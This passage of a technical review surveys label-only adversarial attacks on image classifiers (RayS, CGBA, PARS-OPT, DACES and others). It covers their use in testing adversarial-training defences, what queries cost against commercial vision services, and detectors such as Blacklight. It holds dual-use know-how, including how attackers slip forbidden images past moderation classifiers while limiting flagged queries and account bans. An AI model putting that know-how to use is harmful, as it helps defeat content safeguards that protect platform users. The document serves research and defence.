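Xu and colleagues changed how the attacker uses the estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps two vectors: the current direction and a running total of past steps. At each iteration, it combines them into a point slightly ahead, estimates how the radius changes there, and updates both vectors. This is a form of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method.

The running total needs an estimate that is right on average, but random probes capture only a small part of the true gradient, so the attacker scales the estimate up. With 200 probes in 150,528 dimensions, the factor is about 1,200. PARS-OPT adds substitute gradients to the same procedure.

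For an idealised version, Xu and colleagues prove that the distance above the minimum shrinks as 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the radius is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which would rule out the local minima where attacks get stuck in practice.

Their table of mean L2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet pictures allows a comparison of momentum, subspaces and substitutes. All the attacks are untargeted.

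| Attack | Substitutes | Subspace | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | no | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | none | no | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | yes | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| CGBA-H | none | yes | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| QEBA | none | yes | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
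| Prior-OPT | two | no | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | one | no | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | two | no | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helps on the Swin Transformer but not on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT does slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Among the attacks without a substitute, CGBA-H beats ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 up to 8,000 queries (a distance of 4.61 against 4.85) and falls behind at 10,000. QEBA, from 2020, beats ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 at every budget. On the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S beats both CGBA-H and QEBA at every budget, and after 10,000 queries its distance is about half that of CGBA-H.

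PARS-OPT with two substitute models has the lowest distance in every column. With only one, its distance on Inception-v4 is just 7% lower than CGBA-H's after 2,000 queries, and higher than QEBA's after 10,000. On Inception-v4, then, a low-frequency subspace helps about as much as a substitute model, and the attacker doesn't need a substitute to use it.

The benefits of substitute models and subspace sampling don't add together. When PARS-OPT with two substitutes drew its random directions from a subspace, its distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries was 20.52, compared with 9.91 without the subspace. After 10,000 queries, it was 3.45 compared with 3.05. The Swin Transformer shows the same pattern.

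### How alike the models must be

How much a substitute helps depends heavily on the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested the same substitute, ResNet-50, against several models. The table gives mean L2 distances after 2,000 and 10,000 queries for Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute, and Prior-OPT, which uses one or two. The second substitute is the convolutional network SENet-154 when the target is ResNet-101, and ConViT, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, when the target is one of the three transformers.

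| Target | No substitute | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.24, 4.75 | 7.10, 2.16 | 6.47, 1.98 |
| Swin Transformer | 53.40, 9.90 | 39.45, 9.62 | 17.98, 4.90 |
| GC ViT | 35.76, 7.19 | 29.09, 5.95 | 16.18, 3.75 |
| ViT | 25.29, 4.57 | 22.70, 5.20 | 11.29, 3.61 |

After 2,000 queries, using ResNet-50 as the substitute reduces the distance by two thirds on its close relative ResNet-101, but by only 10% to 26% on the transformers. After 10,000 queries on ViT, the attack is 14% worse with ResNet-50 than without a substitute. The weights should have protected the attack from a useless gradient, but they can't recover the queries used to measure it or undo early steps towards a part of the boundary that turns out not to be the closest.

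Adding ConViT as a second substitute roughly halves the distance on all three target transformers. On the Swin Transformer, adding three more transformers as substitutes reduces it further, to 12.07 after 2,000 queries and 2.58 after 10,000. On ResNet-101, going from one substitute to five makes much less difference because the first was already a good match.

Architecture only partly explains how much a substitute model helps. When Xu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model built on a large vision transformer, a ResNet-50 substitute reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 47.42 to 26.18. A ConViT substitute reduced it to 20.80, which is only a little better. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't easily predict which substitute will help, so using several different ones is safer.

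A substitute can also provide the starting direction. In one version of Prior-OPT, the attacker first runs the white-box attack PGD on the substitute and starts from the direction it finds. On Inception-v4, this lowered the distance at 2,000 queries from 18.14 to 12.19 but raised the distance at 10,000 queries from 4.03 to 4.55. The PGD start may lead the attack to a nearby part of the boundary that it then has trouble leaving. On ViT, the same kind of start helped at both query budgets, but only slightly at the larger one.

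In targeted attacks, substitute models help early in the search but hurt later. On Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues measured a mean distance of 43.91 after 2,000 queries for PARS-OPT with two substitutes, and 59.15 for ARS-OPT-S, which uses none. After 20,000 queries, the distance was 12.32 for PARS-OPT, 11.56 for CGBA-H and 7.38 for ARS-OPT-S. Part of ARS-OPT-S's later advantage comes from searching in a subspace, but PARS-OPT still finished behind it when using the same subspace, at 7.84 with one substitute and 8.33 with two. On the Swin Transformer, however, ARS-OPT-S led the targeted comparison even at 2,000 queries.

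One likely reason is that a direction leading to the target class on the attacked model may lead to a different class on the substitute. The attacker then has to pick another class for the substitute, and the substitute's gradient describes the boundary of that class.

### Learning from the labels instead

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* presents DACES, an untargeted attack that uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES to learn, during the attack, which kinds of change work against an unknown target. In each generation, the attacker draws usually 23 changes from a bell-shaped distribution. Changes that give a wrong label and have a small L2 distance rank highest, and the attacker shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them.

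Fully describing the distribution's shape would take a table of 150,528 × 150,528 numbers, so DACES stores only one variance per dimension. It also searches a smaller space than the full set of pixel values. It queries only selected members of the population, which lets it run 80% more generations on the same query budget.

DACES searches outwards from the source image. At first every change is too small to alter the correct label, so the attacker can't use labels to rank the population. The attacker keeps the distribution centred on the source and widens it each generation until wrong labels appear. A random start far away would give a wrong label at once, but the attack would need more generations to shrink the change.

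The paper reports that DACES has a success rate of 100% and the lowest average L2 distance across several ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks, ahead of HopSkipJump, CGBA, the Triangle Attack and an earlier evolution strategy. An attack can achieve the lowest average by avoiding very bad results on any one network, so DACES may not be the best on each. DACES also finds small changes that the other attacks miss. On ImageNet, an ideal combination of the earlier attacks did 55% worse than one that included DACES.

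## Can label-only attacks expose defences that only look robust?

Most of the networks in the tests so far had no defence. The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. Many published defences were much weaker than their developers reported, because the attacks used to test them had failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Chen and Gu propose using RayS to check for such cases.

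### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change δ to each picture x with label y:

minimise over the weights: the average of max loss(x + δ, y), where no value in δ exceeds ε.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it by running PGD on each batch of training pictures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call adversarial training one of the few defences that attackers had not yet defeated. However, it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. The original adversarially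 trained network classifies 87.14% of unaltered pictures correctly and 44.04% under attack.

Later defences change parts of standard adversarial training. TRADES adjusts the balance between accuracy on unaltered pictures and robustness. Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering a training picture as soon as the network gets it wrong. Feature Scattering creates its altered pictures without using labels, and Adversarial Interpolation alters the labels as well as the pictures. The papers introducing the last three reported better accuracy under attack than the standard method achieves.

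### How gradient attacks fail

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This gradient is a sum in which every term has a factor of either 1 − p or the probability of a wrong class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the terms are close to zero, and rounding can make them exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

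A developer can make a network's gradient vanish by accident. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 doesn't change any label, but it pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. A cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a set of more varied attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

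Rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so with the same random draws, RayS, SurFree and CGBA each make the same queries and find the same adversarial example as they would without it.

### RayS against five defences

Chen and Gu attacked the five defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network still classified correctly. PGD and CW are white-box attacks with 20 steps, while SignHunter and Square use only the network's output scores.

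| Defence | No attack | PGD | SignHunter | CW | Square | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| Sensible | 91.9 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

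On the first two defences, RayS is slightly weaker than PGD, as expected of an attack with much less information. On the three newer defences, it leaves 20 to 29 percentage points less accuracy than PGD does, so they rank as the best of the five under PGD but the worst under RayS. Running PGD and CW for 100 steps lowered the accuracy they left by at most 2.4 points, so the gap isn't simply due to the white-box attacks stopping too early.

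Even HopSkipJump left less accuracy than PGD on Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, although it was far behind on standard adversarial training.

Chen and Gu also report the average distance to the boundary, which is the mean L-infinity distance, over all test pictures, at which an attack reaches a wrong label. It doesn't depend on a chosen limit. With RayS, it was 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but 0.029 to 0.031 for the other three defences. The measure depends heavily on the attack, since HopSkipJump gave 0.060 and Sign-OPT 0.202 on the same adversarially trained network. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true average, so distances from different attacks aren't comparable.

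### Is the loss function to blame?

The results in the table depend more on which loss an attack maximises than on its access to the network. PGD and SignHunter maximise cross-entropy, while CW and Square maximise the margin S, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. On Feature Scattering, accuracy is about 70% under the cross-entropy attacks and about 56% under the margin attacks.

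Chen and Gu argue that a loss can be a poor measure of how close a picture is to being misclassified. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for two altered pictures of a cat. For one, the remaining 0.4 all goes to "dog", and for the other it is spread over nine classes. Both have the same cross-entropy, but the first is much closer to a wrong label. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always better for the attack.

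The margin does distinguish these two pictures, but even with 100 steps, CW left the three newer defences with accuracy 10 to 22 points higher than RayS did. Chen and Gu say that similar examples exist for the margin, but don't give one.

Croce and Hein's results suggest a more specific cause. Their loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. They used it in an improved version of PGD, first accepting any wrong class and then aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table compares the accuracy left by these attacks with that left by RayS. AutoAttack is their full set of attacks. The RayS figures come from Chen and Gu's code repository, which also covers the original adversarially trained network. (The 54.0% above is for a retrained copy.)

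| Defence | Cross-entropy | New loss, any wrong class | New loss, each wrong class | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 50.7 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 54.04 | 53.10 | 53.08 | 57.3 |
| Sensible | 56.64 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 34.22 | 43.9 |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 | 46.9 |

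Aiming at each class lowers accuracy by about 12 points on the three newer defences and by less than 2 on the other two. The gradients of these networks were evidently still useful. An attack that accepts any wrong class tends to pursue whichever currently scores highest, and in these networks that often failed. RayS also accepts any wrong class but doesn't follow the scores, which may be why it beat the untargeted gradient attacks. It did worse than the targeted ones on all five defences.

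### Did RayS overstate robustness too?

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD; FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change; and Square, with 5,000 queries. A picture counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random components, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

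By this standard, RayS overstated the robustness of all five defences by 4 to 10.5 points. Both groups used the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but the accuracies they reported on unaltered pictures differ by up to 1.3 points, so they may have tested slightly different versions of some networks. Both tests ranked TRADES first, standard adversarial training second and the three newer defences last, so RayS got the important part of the ranking right.

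Chen and Gu's repository lists RayS results for 16 networks, and 14 of them have a clear counterpart on the RobustBench leaderboard. All 14 kept more accuracy under RayS than under AutoAttack, by an average of about 6 points. Chen and Gu warn that the RayS figure can be too high for a truly robust network, and they recommend AutoAttack for the best estimate.

RayS therefore detects large overstatements but can miss smaller ones. It found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for only four of the 16 networks: the three newer defences above and MART, another form of adversarial training. MART's reported accuracy was 65.0%, which fell to 62.2% under RayS and 56.29% under AutoAttack. RayS missed the overstatement for MMA, a method that trains for a large distance to the decision boundary. The developers reported 47.2%, and accuracy was 47.7% under RayS but 41.44% under AutoAttack.

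More queries would probably not have closed the gap between RayS and the gradient attacks. In the test of five defences, both the accuracy and the average distance levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. By then, RayS had probably reached sign patterns that no single flip could improve, although the gradient attacks still found adversarial examples for some of the same pictures.

### Later attacks on defended networks

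Later papers use defended networks mainly to compare attacks. Reza and colleagues ran CGBA and CGBA-H against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images and found that both did much better than the earlier attacks. CGBA and CGBA-H also did well on 200 targeted pairs.

Reza and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, which helps an attack guided by the normal vector. A flat boundary should help SurFree too, but CGBA also benefits because its estimates of the normal vector stay valid as it moves. Reza and colleagues didn't measure the curvature of this network's boundary, so the explanation is untested.

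The CGBA experiments also didn't include a white-box attack for comparison, which would show how much of the network's weakness CGBA finds. Croce and Hein's results offer a rough reference point. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network from the same software library, AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 3 lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 28.3%, so about half of the correctly classified pictures have an adversarial example within a distance of 3. If CGBA's median distance on that network stayed far above 3, the attack would be missing much closer examples.

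Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained WideResNets with at most 1,000 queries, using 200 pictures per dataset. The table gives the success rates. Those for DPAttack are from the version that adapts to each picture.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TtBA | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| ADBA | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| RayS | 20.5% | 44.5% |
| DPAttack | 21.0% | 48.5% |

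The sign-flipping attacks are again far ahead of those that estimate the normal vector. This doesn't contradict the CGBA result, which concerns L2 distance. ADBA no longer leads RayS, as the two differ by one image on each dataset. ADBA's successful attacks on ImageNet still needed fewer queries, with a median of 58 against 91 for RayS.

The choice of attack would greatly change an evaluator's opinion of these networks. The CIFAR-10 network keeps 95.5% of its original accuracy under HopSkipJump but only 79.5% under RayS. Even 79.5% is probably much too high, because in Chen and Gu's test with 40,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 38% of the pictures that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, and PGD on 42%.

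Xu and colleagues tested their momentum attack, ARS-OPT, and PARS-OPT, which adds substitute models, on adversarially trained ImageNet networks and on MIMIR, a 2025 defence they describe as state of the art on RobustBench. They report that their attacks achieved the best results under L2 distance. The substitute was itself an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the attacker had a model with a similar defence. Like the CGBA results, these rank the attacks but don't show how robust MIMIR is.

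### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces a picture that anyone can submit to the network to confirm the wrong label. Every attack therefore sets an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under the permitted changes, and the lowest limit is the most informative. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. With 40,000 queries per picture, Sign-OPT left the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 85.1% accuracy, while PGD left it at 51.1%.

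Only a mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a network's accuracy under attack. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, the proven minimum is 32.24% and AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Randomness in a defence can make an attack fail even when the network is weak. Label-only attacks end almost on the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the network can restore the correct label. FAB also ends near the boundary, so Croce and Hein left it out of three of their nine tests of randomised defences. In their test of JEM-10, FAB left accuracy at 63.07%, while their other attacks reduced it to 9.92%. A label-only attack could likewise make a weak defence look robust unless it allows for random outputs, as PopSkipJump does.

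AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use it as their standard test but also invite attacks designed for particular defences, partly so that developers don't tune their defences to AutoAttack alone. One defence on the leaderboard keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy, and 30 restarts of Square plus one more run of PGD lowered that to 7.40%. Adversarial examples built on a related network lowered another defence's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. Yao, Bielik and colleagues developed a program that automatically assembles an attack for each defence, and its attacks were stronger than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences.

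A label-only attack is most useful after AutoAttack, on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. Any success there proves that AutoAttack overestimated the network's robustness, and the evaluator can then design an attack for that defence. RayS suits this role under L-infinity distance because it has no settings to tune and doesn't depend on gradients or scores. Running it for 10,000 queries takes 10,000 forward passes per picture. AutoAttack needs up to 5,000 queries and about 1,900 gradient steps, each requiring roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so adding RayS would about double the computation for those pictures.

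## What does a query cost against a deployed service?

The papers on RayS, SurFree and CGBA count every query equally. That suits an evaluator who runs the network on their own machine, where each forward pass takes about the same amount of compute. An attacker who queries someone else's service has to pay for each answer, wait for it and avoid getting blocked. The operator influences the price, the wait and the risk of being blocked, all of which can be far greater for some queries than for others.

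### Money

Budgets of 300, 1,000 and 20,000 queries cover most of the range in the published tests. RayS needed a median of about 300 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 in its original test, SurFree's designers aimed for fewer than 1,000, and the main CGBA tests went up to 20,000. The table shows what each budget costs for one image, before free allowances. The prices come from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* as of July 2026 and Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* as of September 2025.

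| Queries | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0.30 | $0.45 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| 20,000 | $20.00 | $30.00 |

Google Cloud doesn't charge for the first 1,000 labels each month, which covers the two smaller budgets. AWS gives new customers up to $200 in credit, enough for 200,000 queries.

These prices will deter few people who want to alter a single picture, but they do hinder research. Attacking 1,000 pictures with 20,000 queries each, as in the CGBA tests, would cost $13,200 at AWS even after volume discounts. When Liu and colleagues tested commercial services, they compared their attack with only one other because of the cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that earlier tests on commercial systems used only three to five images.

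### Time

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* reports how long several attacks take to make 30,000 queries for one ImageNet picture on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. The paper's own attack, DACES, took 25 seconds; CGBA-H took 75, the Triangle Attack 126 and an earlier evolution strategy 301. On the much smaller CIFAR-100 pictures, DACES and CGBA-H both took about 24 seconds. HopSkipJump ran only on an ordinary processor, where it took 4,743 seconds and DACES took 4,332. The comparison doesn't include RayS or SurFree.

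Much of the difference probably depends on how many images an attack can submit at once. The earlier evolution strategy creates one new image at a time, while DACES creates a whole generation. CGBA can submit all the probes for one estimate together. RayS, however, needs the label from one flip before it can choose the next, so it would probably use a graphics card poorly.

Against a remote service, the operator's rate limit matters more than the attack's speed. Google Cloud allows each project 1,800 label requests a minute by default, so 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 30,000 take almost 17, and saving 50 seconds of computation makes little difference. The free tier in Microsoft's *Azure AI Vision pricing* allows only 20 transactions a minute, so 300 queries take 15 minutes, 1,000 take 50 minutes and 20,000 take nearly 17 hours.

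### Queries that land on the forbidden side

Many deployed classifiers exist to catch forbidden material, such as malware or sexual images. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of cost for these systems. An upload that the classifier accepts costs the attacker almost nothing. If the classifier flags the upload as forbidden, the operator may slow down, suspend or close the account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

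total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.

Whether an image counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's label, so a successful adversarial example counts as unflagged even if it shows something forbidden.

For an attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture accepted, the source image's own label is the forbidden one. Every query that returns the original label is therefore a flagged query. The algorithms give a rough idea of how often this happens:

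- **HopSkipJump and CGBA** use most of their queries on probes around a boundary point, and about half of these land on the forbidden side.
- **RayS** rejects a flip when the label is still the original one, so every rejected flip is a flagged query. Its binary searches also produce many flags, because an accepted flip often shortens the radius only slightly. If the new radius is 95% of the old one, the first four midpoints all fall short of the boundary.
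- **SurFree** gets six flags from each direction it gives up. If half of its directions succeed and half of the queries in its binary searches are flagged, the overall share is around 70%.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, treating each image's original class as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255.

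| Distance | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Opt | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

The classifier flagged close to half of HopSkipJump's queries, as expected. For RayS, it flagged 67% of the single-query checks and 78% of the binary-search queries.

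Under L-infinity distance, a larger share of queries is flagged for RayS than for HopSkipJump, but RayS triggers far fewer flags in total because it needs so few queries. HopSkipJump makes 11 times as many queries as RayS and gets 7 times as many flags, so RayS still ranks ahead when only flags are counted, but by a smaller margin.

Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test SurFree or CGBA, but if the estimates above are right, 1,000 queries would produce about 500 flags for CGBA and 700 for SurFree. CGBA also got closer to the source image than SurFree with 1,000 queries in most of the tests by Reza and colleagues, so weighting flagged queries more heavily would probably increase its advantage.

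### How expensive is a flag?

Debenedetti and colleagues used Facebook's and Twitter's published rules to estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Facebook, for example, lets a user put 1,000 photos in an album but blocks an account from posting for a day after seven violations. The estimate assumes that the main expense is setting up new accounts. The platforms don't publish how their filters work, so the estimate is only an educated guess.

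They also ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. It reached a median L-infinity distance of 32/255 after 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. At seven flags per account, attacking one picture would take about 25 accounts. The queries would cost 23 cents at AWS's price for detecting unsafe content, so the accounts are likely to be the larger expense.

Attackers can also reduce flagged queries by sending more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues built a version of RayS that needed less than half as many flagged queries on their own test models, but two to three times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff is much worse under L2 distance. Their best L2 attack reduced HopSkipJump's flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, and the L2 versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Limits on both flagged and total queries would make this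 approach impractical.

### Detecting similar queries

A general labelling service can look for many slightly different versions of one picture, which label-only attacks submit and ordinary users rarely do. It can't use flags to recognise an attack because it has no forbidden class.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this to detect attacks. The system reduces each submitted image to a fingerprint, a small set of hash values computed from parts of the image. Two nearly identical images share most of these values. When a new fingerprint shares enough values with a stored one, the system treats the query as part of an attack. It looks up matches in a hash table, so the average search time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries.

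Li and colleagues tested the detector Blacklight against five attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. It recognised more than 90% of the queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack.

This coverage matters because banning an account does little to stop an attacker, who can move to a new one and continue from the best image found so far. Rejecting every recognised query withholds the labels from the attacker, and no attack in the tests succeeded against this defence. An older detector recognised fewer than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against it.

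In a 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight detected every run of four standard attacks on a vision transformer. The table gives the average number of queries before detection and the attacks' success rates within 100 queries on the same model without a detector.

| Attack | Queries before detection | Success without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 9 | 10.0% |
| RayS | 5 | 22.0% |
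| ADBA | 2 | 35.5% |
| TtBA | 11 | 9.0% |

None of these attacks succeeded with Blacklight in place. The test didn't include SurFree or CGBA, but Blacklight would probably detect them early too, because both begin with a binary search whose last few images are almost identical. CGBA's probes are also almost identical to one another.

Adaptive attacks have since beaten detectors of this kind, including Blacklight.

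### Tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services with ImageNet pictures and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The version of their attack that adapts to each picture succeeded on 75% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the service. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average, which would cost two or three cents at the prices above. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83% and averaged 26 to 105 queries. When Liu and colleagues doubled the limit, their attack succeeded on at least 97% on every service.

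Neither price nor an ordinary rate limit protects against an attack that needs only 20 queries. But the attack only had to change a label, and labelling services often have many overlapping labels, so some of the changes may be as harmless as "pet" instead of "dog". Liu and colleagues didn't run RayS, SurFree or CGBA on these services, so the results give little evidence about those attacks.

The detector of sexual images was harder to fool. RayS needed 225 queries, and the resulting changes were noticeable. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that rounding is partly responsible. The service accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so pixels can change only in steps of 1, while RayS normally measures distances much more finely. Rounding should affect CGBA even more, since its noise is far smaller than one step. Nobody has tested the same classifier with and without rounding, so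 the effect of rounding is uncertain.

### What operators can do

An operator with a forbidden class can count flagged queries and suspend accounts that collect too many. Measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues support this approach, since even the version of RayS they built to avoid flags typically needed 79 to 181 flagged queries per picture. They also propose measuring a defence by the number of flagged queries an attacker needs to succeed. Operators can run that test on their own model without paying for queries. Suspensions are less effective if attackers can easily get new accounts, and no published trial on a real platform has measured how easily they can.

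Similarity detection has the best results against standard attacks if the operator compares queries across accounts and rejects each match. It isn't enough on its own against adaptive attacks. Before rejecting any queries, operators should check how often legitimate users send near-duplicates, such as video frames or repeated uploads.

Rate limits are easy to apply, and Google Cloud lets its customers set lower ones for individual users. A daily limit of 1,000 queries would stretch a 20,000-query attack to 20 days, but a typical RayS attack on an undefended network could finish within one day's limit. An attacker can also split the queries across several accounts.

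There is less evidence for adding randomness to the input or the output as a defense. Liu and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-18, and their attack succeeded on every picture, using 20 to 29 queries on average. However, the attack changed each pixel value by an average of about 19 out of 255, so randomness might still help against attackers who need smaller changes.

All these measures depend on the attacker sending many queries. An attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model may need to submit it only once. Such attacks succeed less often, but the operator can't detect them by watching for repeated queries. Adversarial training can help against these attacks too, because it makes the classifier itself harder to fool.
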